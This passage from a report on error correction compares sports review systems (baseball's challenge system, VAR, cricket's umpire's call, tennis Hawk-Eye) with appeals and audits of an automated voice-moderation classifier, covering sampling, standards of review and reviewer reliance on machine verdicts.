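In the spring 2025 test, players challenged 2.6% of called pitches (those the batter lets go by, so the umpire has to rule). If 54% of those challenges succeed, the system corrects 0.026 × 0.54, or about 1.4% of called pitches. Players challenged a little more often in 2026, at about 3.0% of called pitches, and about 1.6% were corrected. These rates come from dividing the season's total challenges and corrections by the 354,722 called pitches in the two samples that Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used, which together cover almost the whole season.

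To find the share of errors corrected, we also need to know how many errors there were. During the 2024 season, umpires called 10.9% of pitches inside the strike zone balls and 6.3% of pitches outside it strikes, according to Associated Press' *Teams successful on 52.2% of ball/strike challenges during spring training*. Combining those rates requires the mix of pitches. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* puts 68% of called pitches outside the zone in 2025. If the mix was the same in 2024, the overall error rate was

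0.32 × 10.9% + 0.68 × 6.3% = 7.8%

Correcting 1.4% of calls would then fix about 18% of the errors, and correcting 1.6% would fix about 21%. Before the season, FanGraphs forecast 2.1 corrections per game out of 10.9 missed calls, or 19%.

These estimates mix two definitions of the strike zone. China Daily's *Seeing things differently* (2026) explains that the league's published error rates used to rely on a zone at the front of home plate, set by the batter's stance. The challenge system uses a zone at the middle of the plate, set by his height, so a pitch can touch one zone and miss the other. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* estimates that grading earlier umpires on the new zone lowers their accuracy by about half a percentage point. That would raise the error rate to about 8.3% and lower the share of errors corrected to 19%.

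Umpires also changed how they called pitches. Lee and colleagues measured every season since 2015 against the new zone, looking at pitches near its edges, where most mistakes happen. Depending on the type of pitch, the error rate in 2026 was 16% to 29% below the average of the previous 11 seasons. If total errors fell by a quarter from 8.3%, about 6.2% of calls were wrong and challenges fixed about 26% of them. The system therefore probably corrected between a fifth and a quarter of wrong calls in its first season.

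Some of those errors were large. When the side hurt by the call still had a challenge, batters contested only about 19% to 30% of calls that were wrong by one to three inches, and the fielding side contested about 31% to 65%. Lee and colleagues also found that players' choices matched what they could see at the time much better than the exact location of the pitch. Players have about a second to decide, so they may not have noticed many of these errors.

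Players tend to use challenges where a correction matters, so counting errors understates the value of the challenge system. According to Pipping-Gamón and colleagues, a player with perfect knowledge of every pitch could have recovered 1.347 runs per game in the second half of the season. Actual players recovered 0.452, about a third. Challenges therefore seem to repair a larger share of the harm than of the errors, which supports letting affected people choose what gets reviewed.

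Even a correctly measured error rate means little without its denominator. China Daily reports that umpires called strikes on 2.1% of pitches outside the zone in 2024, while the Associated Press reports 6.3%. The two figures agree if the 2.1% is a share of all pitches thrown. Umpires call about half of all pitches, and 68% of those are outside the zone, so called pitches outside the zone make up about 34% of the total. Multiplying 34% by 6.3% gives 2.1%.

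### What appeal figures leave out

Most moderation systems have nothing like the cameras that track unchallenged pitches, so appeals are often the only public evidence of their errors. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to publish how many complaints they received about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reversed. It rightly has a separate requirement for indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools, because the error rate can't be calculated from the complaint figures.

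Two hypothetical platforms each mute 1,000 speakers. Each receives 90 appeals and reverses 45 of the appealed mutes, all correctly. Both publish an appeal rate of 9% and an overturn rate of 50%.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers wrongly muted | 500 | 50 |
| Of those, how many appealed | 45 (9%) | 45 (90%) |
| Speakers rightly muted | 500 | 950 |
| Of those, how many appealed | 45 (9%) | 45 (4.7%) |
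| Wrong mutes never corrected | 455 | 5 |

On platform A, half the mutes were wrong and hardly anyone got a remedy, while platform B made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed nearly all of them. An outsider cannot use the two published percentages to distinguish the platforms, because two figures are not enough to work out the three unknowns they depend on: the share of mutes that were wrong, the appeal rate among the wrongly muted, and the appeal rate among the rightly muted.

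The figures do set a minimum error rate. If reviewers are right whenever they reverse a decision, at least 4.5% of the mutes on each platform were wrong. In baseball, the same method gives a minimum of 1.6%, far below the likely error rate of 6% to 8%.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company, under Article 21 of the Act. The overturn rates of these bodies are even harder to generalise from. Only people who know the body exists and care enough to use it will bring a case, and many will already have lost an appeal to the platform. A high rate of decisions against a platform shows that its own complaint process fails to correct some mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are.

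Appeals reveal even less about misses. Article 20 lets someone who reported illegal content complain if the platform declined to act, so a few misses do reach a reviewer. But the victim in a voice chat may have left the game without reporting anything, and a child who is being manipulated may not realize there is anything to report.

People can have good reasons not to appeal a wrong decision. A five-minute mute may end before the speaker finds the appeal form. Others may not know that a program acted against them, may struggle to write in the platform's language, or may expect the company to back its own software. Someone who relies on an account may worry that complaining will draw attention to it. These reasons do not affect everyone equally, so the people who appeal can differ sharply from those who were wronged.

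Baseball offers some evidence about one of them, the size of the stakes. In the spring 2025 test, players challenged 6.9% of called pitches on a full count, when the next call decides the batter's turn, and won 44% of those challenges. On the first pitch to a batter, they challenged only 1.9% and won 57%. People ask for review on weaker grounds when more is at stake. A platform should therefore expect more appeals against account closures than against short mutes, and may well see a lower overturn rate on them, even if the program is equally accurate in both. That lower rate would not show that the closure decisions were more accurate.

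### An audit of actions and non-actions

An audit sample, a set of decisions picked at random for review, has to cover cases where the program acted and cases where it did nothing. The two groups need separate samples because they differ so much in size. In the earlier illustration with Roblox's error rates, the program flags 1,060 of every 100,000 clips and leaves 98,940 alone.

For the flagged clips, the usual formula for the sample size at 95% confidence is

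n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

where p is the share of decisions that are wrong and E is the margin of error. An operator that has no idea of p should use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of three percentage points then takes 1,068 clips, and a margin of five points takes 385. The size of the platform hardly matters, because a sample of 1,068 is about as precise for a million mutes as for 50,000. But each group that the operator wants to report on, such as speakers of one language, needs a sample of its own.

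The clips that the program left alone are much harder to audit. In the illustration, 39 of the 98,940 contain violations, or about one in 2,500. To estimate the number of missed violations to within 25%, the operator would need to listen to more than 150,000 randomly chosen clips to find about 60 of them.

Sampling by score, as in the earlier test of reviewers against a model, helps up to a point. Suppose that 2,000 of the unflagged clips scored just below the threshold and contain 30 of the 39 misses. A sample of 1,000 of these would turn up about 15, enough to put the number of misses in that group between roughly 15 and 45. The other 96,940 clips contain only nine misses, so a sample of 1,000 from this group would probably contain none. But when a sample of n clips contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 0.3%, or about 290 misses, several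 times the actual total of 39. To bring the limit down to 30, reviewers would have to hear about 9,700 clips and find no violations.

At 20 seconds a clip, the review would take 54 hours. A large company can do that a few times a year, but a small one may not be able to. Strangers would also listen to thousands of harmless conversations. The operator can reduce the intrusion by removing names and keeping clips short, although a very short clip may lack the context needed to judge it. If the review would still take too much time or be too intrusive, the operator should publish the wide limit and admit that it does not know how much the program misses.

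The plan comes to five steps:

1. Log every decision, including each decision to do nothing, with its score.
2. Draw at least 1,068 actions at random each quarter, and more if the results are to be split by language or type of penalty.
3. Draw non-actions separately from clips that users reported, clips that scored just below the threshold and all the rest, with the largest sample from the last group.
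4. Mix the clips together, so that reviewers cannot tell which ones the program acted on.
5. Weight each group by its share of real traffic, and publish false alarms and misses separately, with their margins of error.

The last step matters because a single accuracy figure can be almost meaningless when violations are rare. In the illustration, the program makes 999 false alarms and 39 misses, so it is wrong about 1.04% of clips. A program that never flagged a clip would have higher overall accuracy. It would be wrong about only 0.1% of clips, because 100 in 100,000 break the rules, but it would miss every violation.

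Several honest percentages can describe the same program:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many harmless clips does it flag? | 999 of 99,900 | 1% |
| How many of its flags are wrong? | 999 of 1,060 | 94% |
| How many violations does it miss? | 39 of 100 | 39% |
| How many of the clips it leaves alone are violations? | 39 of 98,940 | 0.04% |

A company that wanted to look good could publish only the first and last answers. The second matters most to someone who has been muted, and the third to someone who has been threatened.

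Umpires' records show that one kind of error can become less common while the other becomes more common. In 2025 the league narrowed the margin it allowed when grading umpires, and their overall accuracy reached a record 92.8%. But FanGraphs found that their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points because they had become more willing to call balls. Lee and colleagues found a sharper split for changeups, a type of slow pitch, near the edges of the zone. In 2026 umpires wrongly called strikes on 20.2% of the changeups outside the zone, down from an average of 40.8% in earlier seasons, but wrongly called balls on 18.1% of the ones inside it, up from 13.3%. The combined error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.2%, which masks the increase in wrongly called balls.

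An audit also helps the operator interpret the appeal figures. Suppose it shows that the program wrongly mutes English and Portuguese speakers equally often, but that wrongly muted English speakers are three times as likely to appeal. The operator then knows that many wrongly muted Portuguese speakers get no remedy, and can check whether the appeal form is available in Portuguese.

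## How reviewers treat the first decision

Audits and appeals measure errors only as accurately as the reviewers judge them. Most reviewers know what the first decision was. The rules may require them to uphold it unless it was plainly wrong, and a colleague or a program may already have recommended an answer. Such rules and recommendations can change the number of reversals even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

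### Three standards of review

Baseball's challenge system gives the umpire's call no weight. If the cameras show a pitch a fraction of an inch outside the zone, a called strike becomes a ball. Player challenges in tennis work the same way, using a camera system called Hawk-Eye. Its maker reports an average error of 3.6 millimetres, according to *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026).

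Review rules in football and American football favor the first decision. Football's video assistant referee (VAR) protocol allows a change only for a clear and obvious error. Slate quotes an even stricter National Football League (NFL) standard, which required the referee to have "indisputable visual evidence" to reverse a call. In cricket, the review measures the ball's path, but the umpire's original decision stands if the result is close.

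| Standard | When the reviewer reverses | Where sport uses it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide afresh | The reviewer's own answer is different | Baseball's ABS, tennis challenges | The second look is much more accurate |
| Clear error | The reviewer is sure the first decision was wrong | VAR, American football | Fewer interruptions, and respect for the official on the field |
| Keep close calls | The measurement falls outside a set margin | Leg-before-wicket decisions in cricket | The tracking system has to predict part of the ball's path |

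Deciding afresh makes sense only if the reviewer is more accurate than whoever decided first. Suppose both are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 18% of cases, and each will be right in half of those. A reviewer who always imposes their own answer would reverse 18% of the decisions without improving accuracy.

One reason for appeal judges to defer to the trial court on questions of fact is that the trial court saw the witnesses in person. Magnuson and Thumma imagine a trial in which the only eyewitness testifies by video and the other key evidence is security footage. The appeal judges could watch everything the jury watched, so this reason for deferring would not apply. But Sabatino (2026) warns that recorded evidence is "often in the eye of the beholder", so a second viewing may only replace one person's reading with another's.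 Similarly, a moderator who hears only the clip that the classifier scored may only replace the classifier's reading with their own.

### When doubt should favour the first decision

A standard of review implies a view about which mistake is worse. Let A be the harm from leaving a wrong decision in place, B the harm from reversing a right one, and p the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the first decision was wrong. The reviewer should reverse when

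pA > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B ÷ (A + B)

If reversing a correct decision is as bad as leaving a wrong one in place, the reviewer should reverse whenever the first decision was more likely wrong than right. Slate notes that this follows ordinary legal thinking, in which choosing the more likely verdict usually produces the fewest errors. A reviewer who requires 95% certainty before reversing is treating a wrong reversal as 19 times as harmful as a wrong decision left in place.

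Several arguments support giving the first decision some extra weight. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so taking back a goal may hurt one team more than awarding it helps the other. People also tend to blame an official more for causing an error than for failing to correct one. A demanding standard for overturning the first decision keeps reviews short and discourages officials from reopening every close call.

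None of these arguments comes close to justifying a ratio of 19 to 1. The team wrongly denied a goal is harmed too, and its supporters know from the replay that the call was wrong. Blaming officials more for acting than for failing to act is also a doubtful basis for a rule, because the wronged team suffers equally either way. Time limits and restrictions on what officials can review would keep the game moving without leaving known errors in place.

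A better argument is that the first decision is evidence. In the football trials, referees were right the first time in 92.1% of checked incidents, so the odds were almost 12 to 1 in the referee's favour before anyone watched a replay. Suppose the replay shows something that is five times as likely if the referee was wrong as if he was right. The chance that he was wrong is still only about 30%, so a reviewer who wanted only the right answer would leave the decision alone.

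The same reasoning gives the opposite result for the voice classifier. In the earlier illustration with Roblox's error rates, 999 of 1,060 flagged clips were harmless, so the odds are about 16 to 1 against the flag before the reviewer considers other evidence. Suppose the players' chat history is five times as likely if the speaker meant a real threat as if he did not. The chance that he meant one is still about 23%. Under a clear-error standard, the reviewer would have to uphold the penalty, because a 77% chance of innocence does not make the flag clearly wrong.

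An operator should therefore not apply football's standard of deference to flags like these. Reviewers should judge each flag afresh, knowing how often such flags turn out to be right. Deference might suit a different program if an audit had found its decisions to be very accurate.

Demanding standards are also hard to maintain. Guggenheim argued that officials using the replay rule the NFL introduced in 1999 had reversed far more calls than met its standard. MyJoyOnline reports the same complaint in soccer, where refereeing chiefs at a UEFA meeting criticised "lengthy, microscopic reviews" and wanted VAR to return to correcting blatant mistakes. Reviewers may find it difficult to uphold a call once they are fairly sure it was wrong.

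### Cricket's half a ball

Cricket has the most exact rule for close calls. A batter can be out leg before wicket (lbw) if the ball hits his body, usually a leg, and would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three stumps and two bails behind him. Nobody can see whether the blocked ball would have hit the wicket, so cameras track it to the point of impact and software projects the rest of its path.

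ECB's *Decision Review System* (2026), the rules for English domestic cricket, divide the result into three categories at each of two points.

| | Clearly in the bowler's favour | Umpire's call | Clearly in the batter's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ball hit the batter | The ball's centre was in line with the wicket | Part of the ball was in line, but not its centre | No part of the ball was in line |
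| Where it would have gone | It would have hit, with its centre inside the wicket's outline | It would have hit, but with its centre outside the outline | It would have missed |

A "not out" decision can change to "out" only if both results clearly favour the bowler, but one result clearly in the batter's favour is enough to reverse an "out" decision. The same ball can therefore lead to opposite final decisions. If a third of it would have clipped the outside of a stump, the umpire's first decision stands, whether it was "out" or "not out".

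(These conditions apply when the batter tried to play the ball with his bat. The rules are less generous if he did not. There is also no umpire's call on where the ball bounced: if its centre landed outside the wicket on the batter's leg side, he is not out.)

Sportskeeda's *ICC makes key changes to LBW reviews, but sticks with "Umpire's Call"* reports two reasons that Anil Kumble, who chaired the cricket committee of the International Cricket Council (ICC), gave for keeping umpire's call in 2021. He said that the system was meant to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role, and that the technology involves some prediction. The second reason is better, because it explains why cricket defers to the umpire on the ball's predicted path after impact, while tennis accepts a measurement of where the ball landed. It is less convincing for the point of impact, which the cameras record.

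The margin also doesn't reflect the uncertainty well. A cricket ball is about seven centimetres wide, so the centre can be up to about 3.5 centimetres outside the wicket's edge before the ball misses. That margin is the same whether the ball hit the batter half a metre from the stumps or two metres away, although a longer projection leaves more room for error. The rules partly allow for this by letting a "not out" decision stand if the impact was at least 300 centimetres from the stumps, or if it was between 250 and 300 centimetres away and the ball had travelled less than 40 centimetres since bouncing.

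The ICC has also enlarged the lbw target. ESPNcricinfo's *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS* describes how it was widened in 2016, and the 2021 change raised its top edge from the bottom of the bails to the top. The size of the margin is partly a choice about how often batters should be out.

A more recent change takes deference too far. Suppose the umpire gives a batter out because he thinks a fielder caught the ball off the bat. The replay shows that the ball hit only the pad, so the official checks for lbw instead. The older text in ICC's *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)* treated the batter as not out for the lbw check. Under a 2025 change that Wisden's *ICC playing conditions* describes, the original "out" carries over, and the English rules for 2026 also start from the umpire's decision. A close lbw can now go against the batter because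 of the umpire's decision about a catch, even though nobody has made a first decision on the lbw to defer to.

Other parts of cricket's rules offer a better model for moderation. If the replay cannot show whether the ball reached the boundary, the official awards no boundary. If it cannot show whether the ball touched an overhead camera cable, the official assumes it did not. The default depends on the question, not on anyone's first answer. A platform could likewise lift a penalty whenever the reviewer cannot tell whether the speaker broke a rule, even if the program's confidence was high.

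The operator should also record "cannot tell" as a separate answer. Baseball's video officials already do this by ruling "call stands" instead of "call confirmed", as Baseball Prospectus explains. In cricket, a team keeps its review when the decision survives only because of umpire's call. If a platform combines unresolved cases with confirmed ones, its accuracy figures will count every unresolved case as a correct decision by the program.

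### Why referees reverse 95% of decisions at the monitor

Even a reviewer with full authority to disagree may seldom do so. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) examined match reports for all 1,520 Premier League matches from 2021/22 to 2024/25. Referees went to the pitch-side monitor 250 times, about once every six matches. In five of those cases the referee had not seen the incident, so there was no decision to change. In the other 245, referees changed their decision 233 times (95.1%) and kept it 12 times.

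Walker and colleagues tested whether the season, crowd size, score, time in the match or team involved helped predict the referee's choice. None had a detectable effect. They took this as support for the view that officials are consistent and unaffected by outside pressure.

The data don't support that conclusion, because with only 12 decisions upheld, the test could have missed a large effect. The estimated odds of keeping a decision were about 2.5 times as high when it concerned the home team, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 9.8. Home advantage might make no difference at the monitor, or a very large one. The model classified 95.1% of the decisions correctly, the same percentage as a rule that always predicts a reversal.

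Nine of the 12 upheld decisions (75%) concerned the home team. Walker and colleagues suggest that nearby home supporters might influence the referee, and that moving the monitor into the tunnel might help. But home teams were also involved in 60% of all reviews, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Larger samples may be more useful. Böttger and Vischer (2024) studied 1,880 situations that the VAR reviewed across 2,448 games, and concluded that video review only partly counteracts referees' bias.

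One of two plausible explanations for the 95% figure is that the video assistant referee filters out the sound decisions before the referee reviews any. In the earlier trials, *Video assistant referees (VAR)* counted 534 reviews at the monitor after 9,732 checks, or about one for every 18 checks. If the video assistant referee recommends a review only when the mistake is obvious, the referee ought to agree nearly every time.

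The other explanation is that referees yield to advice. Under IFAB's protocol, the VAR describes what the replay shows before the referee looks at it, and picks the angle and speed, although the referee can ask for others. The referee therefore reaches the screen knowing that a colleague with more footage thinks his decision was probably wrong.

A reversal rate does not show which of these explanations is correct. If referees accept every sound recommendation, then they kept all 12 decisions by rejecting unsound ones, and the published figures fit any of the following cases.

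| Unsound recommendations among the 245 | Resisted by the referee | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (5%) | 12, or all of them | 0 |
| 24 (10%) | 12, or half | 12 |
| 49 (20%) | 12, or about a quarter | 37 |

In the first case, the referee is an excellent safeguard. In the last case, the review changed 37 correct decisions to wrong ones, and the referee stopped only a quarter of the bad advice.

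Garretsen and colleagues studied 531 matches in the top Dutch league and found that referees more often kept their original decisions when the video official was young, inexperienced or low-ranked. They interpret this as a sign that such officials more often gave wrong advice. If so, referees rejected at least some of that wrong advice. But referees may also have paid less attention to junior colleagues, regardless of how good their advice was. The difference in rank between the two officials had no detectable effect, which is some evidence against this explanation. Junior officials may also have had more recommendations turned down partly because they made more of them.

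### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An independent panel could judge each incident without knowing what the referee or the VAR had decided. If it agreed with nearly all the reversals, filtering would be the better explanation. If it thought 37 of the original decisions had been right, referees would be accepting too much bad advice.

The Premier League already has a panel that examines important incidents afterwards. Adomonline's *Wider VAR scope and more countdowns for World Cup* reports that over two seasons the panel found 17 players wrongly sent off for two yellow cards, a kind of decision that VAR could not then correct. But to test for yielding, the panel would need clips that don't reveal the outcome, because a member who knows that the referee changed his mind has received much the same hint as the referee did.

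A blind second review would help show why referees reverse decisions. Researchers could show referees from another league the same replays, at the same angles and speed, and tell only half of them that the video assistant referee had recommended a change. If 90% of the referees who were told reversed a decision and only 70% of the others did, the recommendation would account for the 20-point difference. Some of those extra reversals would be correct, because good advice should influence people, so the researchers would need to compare both groups' decisions with a panel's.

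Planting wrong recommendations tests the safeguard directly. In a training session, the VAR could recommend reversing 40 decisions that a panel had unanimously judged correct. Referees who think for themselves would keep almost all of the original decisions, while referees like those in the last row of the table would keep about ten. Nobody could do this in a real match, because the false advice might decide the result, but a platform can add test clips to a review queue without affecting any user.

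### How tennis officials changed their calls

The prospect of review can also influence the first decision. Almog and colleagues studied how tennis officials' calls changed after players gained the right to challenge them in 2006. Hawk-Eye had already been recording where balls landed at some tournaments, so the researchers could measure mistakes before and after the change, including those nobody challenged.

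They combined those records with lists of challenges and checked the match against video. The final data covered about 474,000 bounces in 698 men's singles matches, 109 without review and 589 with it, and excluded clay-court tournaments. They compared calls on balls that landed at similar distances from the line, allowing for speed, score and the type of match.

With review, the officials became more willing to call close balls in. When balls landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, officials wrongly called them in 8.6 percentage points more often, up from about 25%. When balls landed equally close on the inside, officials wrongly called them out 4.1 points less often. Within 20 millimetres on either side, officials called 49.0% of balls in with review, compared with 42.8% without it.

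The umpires' overall accuracy may have improved slightly. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported an 8% fall in mistakes, based on an earlier version of the research. In the November 2026 version, the error rate for balls within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, again about 8% of the starting rate, but the standard error was 0.8 points, so the fall could be chance. There was no sign that umpires had become careless because the cameras would catch their mistakes.

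For serves within 20 millimetres of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points, a relative increase of 22.9%. For slower shots within 100 millimetres, it fell by 2.3 points, and Almog and colleagues suggest that extra attention may have improved these calls. Serves average 150 kilometres an hour, against 83 for other shots, and officials already know roughly where to look. They may therefore have had little room to see close serves better, so the main change was in which way they guessed.

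The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is harder to correct than a wrong "in" call. If an official wrongly calls a ball in, the players carry on, and a successful challenge usually settles who won the point. If the official wrongly calls it out, the rally stops, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start a second argument in front of the crowd.

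An official who dislikes that argument should sometimes call a ball in even when it was probably out. If both mistakes are equally unpleasant, he should call it in whenever the chance that it was in exceeds 50%. To take an invented figure, if a wrong "out" is one and a half times as unpleasant as a wrong "in", the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. Lee and colleagues describe a model by the tennis researchers that attributes this shift to the unpleasantness of being overruled. The 2026 paper also considers learning, embarrassment and pressure from supervisors as possible causes, but its data cannot separate them.

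Calls later in the same match also suggest that reversals affect officials. Officials became more likely to call close balls in after a challenge changed "out" to "in", and less likely, by a smaller amount, after a change from "in" to "out". In one version of the analysis, the response to each additional wrong "out" was 8.9 points larger than the response to each additional wrong "in". The comparison between tournaments is weaker evidence. When the analysis included only events observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance.

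Players successfully challenged 33.8% of wrong "in" calls within 100 millimetres of the line but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Officials still shifted towards calling balls "in", apparently because having that mistake overturned was less awkward, so they were not simply trying to minimise reversals.

The raw figures show what this did to the final results.

| Per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | First calls with review | Left after challenges |
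|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

A forecast that assumed officials would keep calling as before would have predicted 10.2 remaining mistakes instead of 9.0. Almog and colleagues calculate that the officials' response justified spending about 32% more on review if both kinds of mistake did equal harm and corrections did none. But if a wrong "in" did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out", the same response would make review worth less than forecast.

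Baseball umpires have responded to review too. Lee and colleagues found that in 2026 their called strike zone moved closer to the machine's than earlier trends predicted, while the sharpness of its edges stayed on trend. Umpires seem to have adjusted their zone without getting much better at seeing the pitch. The official zone also changed that year, so the challenge system may not explain the whole shift.

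After the system changed a single call from a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. By the start of the umpires' next game, the researchers could no longer detect any difference.

### Avoiding reversals instead of errors

The people who build a classifier may be judged on how often reviewers overturn its decisions. They can lower that rate without making the classifier more accurate by having it flag fewer cases, because missed threats rarely lead to an appeal.

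Suppose developers respond to a run of embarrassing appeals by raising the score a clip needs before the program mutes the speaker. Per 100,000 clips, false alarms fall from 999 to 300, while misses rise from 39 to 70. If a tenth of wrongly muted speakers appeal successfully, reversals fall from about 100 to 30. The company's public record looks much better, although the program now misses nearly twice as many threats.

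The change might still be right, because fewer innocent people are muted and most flags at the original setting were false. But the developers can't judge this from the reversals, which don't include the 31 additional missed threats. They need to audit both kinds of mistake and estimate how much harm each does. Tennis officials had a similar incentive to choose the mistake that was easier to remedy, whether or not it did less harm to the players.

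Training can build the same problem into the model. If reviewers overturn only clear errors and developers treat every upheld decision as a correct example, the training data will fill with the program's doubtful calls. Suppose the program mutes people for a borderline joke, and reviewers leave the mutes in place because they are not clearly wrong. The next version is trained to treat such jokes as violations, and it mutes people for them with a higher confidence score. Reviewers who see that score may then be even less willing to disagree.

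Developers should therefore train on cases where a reviewer made a fresh judgment and leave out cases where the reviewer could not tell. Operators can also make wrongful actions and wrongful failures to act more equally visible by letting people who report abuse challenge inaction. Operators should distrust any change to the program that reduces reversals unless an audit supports it.

### Too much reliance and too little

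Research on AI advice has found that some reviewers accept too much of a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias, while others reject output that was right.

Almog and colleagues cite several recent studies. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026) found that people whose confidence does not match their accuracy can systematically rely too much or too little on an algorithm. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people may adjust too little when the value of their own information changes. For example, a moderator who gives the program's verdict the same weight in every case will trust it too much when the chat log clearly shows a game, and too little when a muffled clip is the only other evidence.

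Two experiments by David Almog in 2025 found that people relied too little on AI recommendations because they worried about how they looked to others. In one, this happened even though nobody's opinion of them affected their pay. In the other, workers used the recommendations less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their performance suffered. A supervisor who monitors how often moderators agree with the machine, hoping to catch automation bias, might therefore push them into rejecting good advice.

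Concern for reputation can also have the opposite effect and lead reviewers to keep the first decision. Albright (2026) found that a lenient bail recommendation affected judges' decisions even when the information about risk was the same. A judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if things go wrong. Likewise, a moderator who leaves a mute in place can share the blame for a mistake, but one who lifts it is solely responsible if the speaker threatens someone else.

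The harm from a reviewer's tendency to trust or doubt the machine depends on how often the machine is right. For example, a hypothetical trusting reviewer might accept 98% of the machine's correct verdicts but also 40% of its wrong ones, while a sceptical one might accept only 75% of the correct verdicts and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Trusting reviewer is right | Sceptical reviewer is right |
|---|---|---|
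| Machine right 95% of the time | 96% | 76% |
| Machine right 6% of the time, as with the Roblox flags | 62% | 94% |

The sceptical reviewer makes the results much worse when the machine is accurate, and the operator would do better to accept every verdict. The trusting reviewer leaves hundreds of innocent people with a penalty when the flags are weak. No single rate of agreement suits both systems. Operators need to measure separately how often reviewers accept wrong verdicts and how often they reject right ones.

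Giving people more help does not always fix this. Almog and colleagues cite research with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not necessarily improve average performance. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent explanation of why a remark was a threat may persuade a moderator without improving their accuracy.

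### What to put on the reviewer's screen

Reviewers should normally give their own answer before they see the program's. They would listen to the clip, read the surrounding conversation and choose "violation", "no violation" or "cannot tell". They would then see the program's verdict and could change their answer. Keeping both answers shows the operator how often the verdict changed a reviewer's mind, and whether the change was an improvement.

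The evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the program's verdict is mostly indirect. Lee and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people engage deliberately with a decision reduced overreliance, compared with designs that only offered explanations. Judging first is one way to require that engagement. It adds a few seconds per case, and reviewers will sometimes be attached to an answer before they see good advice. If the program has found a fact that the reviewer may need, such as an earlier exchange of addresses, the screen should show it from the start and withhold only the verdict.

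Hiding the verdict works only if the queue also contains clips that the program left alone, as in the audit. Otherwise, reviewers could guess the verdict. The second screen doesn't have to show an exact score. Almog and colleagues cite a finding by Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) that giving people suitably coarser information from an AI risk score can improve their decisions. A message such as "Flags like this are right about one time in 17" may be more useful than a score of 0.93, which looks like near certainty.

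Requiring a written reason may help, but the requirement has to apply to every answer. If reviewers must write a paragraph to reverse the program but only click a button to agree with it, agreeing becomes the easy choice, particularly late in a shift. One sentence naming the fact that decided the case would usually be enough. Lee and colleagues cite research by Lerner and Tetlock showing that accountability can reduce or increase bias, depending on how people expect to justify themselves. A reviewer who expects a manager to favour the program may just get better at justifying agreement with it.

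Cricket officials must not describe their findings as likelihoods, but a platform has good reason to ask reviewers how sure they are. It could then send doubtful cases to a second person and check whether reviewers who say they are 90% sure are right nine times out of ten.

The argument for rotating reviewers draws on evidence that they judge differently, as the Dutch video officials did even though they came from the same pool and swapped between refereeing and video duty. If a platform assigns cases at random, its moderators should get a similar mix over time, so one who upholds far more mutes than the others probably applies a different standard. Rotation also prevents one person's habits from deciding every case in a particular game or language. It does not cure automation bias, though, because a whole team can defer to the same program. Moving people too often may also waste what they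 have learned about a game's slang.

Planted test cases give the most direct evidence of whether the machine's verdict sways reviewers. The operator can take clips that a panel has already judged, attach wrong machine verdicts to some of them, and show each of those clips to half the reviewers with the verdict and to the rest without it. If reviewers misjudge 10% of the clips without a verdict and 30% with a wrong one, the verdict accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. With 100 judgments in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about ±11 points.

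The tests should also include correct verdicts, or reviewers may learn that they can pass by disagreeing. Tests should look like ordinary cases, but reviewers' answers to them must never affect a real user's account. Reviewers should know that some clips are tests but not which ones, and they should see the panel's answer afterwards. If they respond to correction as baseball's umpires did, the effect of one test may be gone by the next shift, so a few clips every day would be better than a long examination once a year.

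## What makes a reviewed decision seem fair

A review can reach the right answer and still seem unfair. At the 2026 World Cup, a penalty in Qatar's match against Switzerland seemed to depend on whether a player had been offside. The penalty went ahead, but the graphic that normally explains an offside check never appeared. FIFA later said the officials had completed the review, but a technical fault had kept the graphic off the screen. By then, Karanasios and colleagues report, supporters and commentators had complained that the lack of information made them distrust the technology.

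Those supporters were objecting to the process. Procedural fairness is psychologists' term for people's sense that someone reached a decision properly, whatever the result. Its four main elements are a chance to speak, consistent treatment of similar cases, a neutral decision-maker and an explanation. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal's 1980 list of rules for fair procedures also included a way to correct bad decisions, so offering a review can itself make a procedure fairer.

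A speaker who did threaten someone can still fairly complain if nobody asked what he meant. Someone muted by mistake may be satisfied if a moderator listens to the clip, explains what went wrong and apologises.

### Baseball's welcome and football's anger

American baseball crowds mostly liked the ABS challenges. When MLB surveyed fans at spring training games in 2025, 72% said the system had improved their experience and 10% said it had made it worse. 69% preferred challenges to human umpires alone. The league was evaluating its own system at exhibition games, and it published no sample size. But the mood lasted into the 2026 season. Front Office Sports' *MLB's New ABS System Hits Fast* (2026) describes Cincinnati fans roaring when challenges overturned two third-strike calls in a row against Eugenio Suárez.

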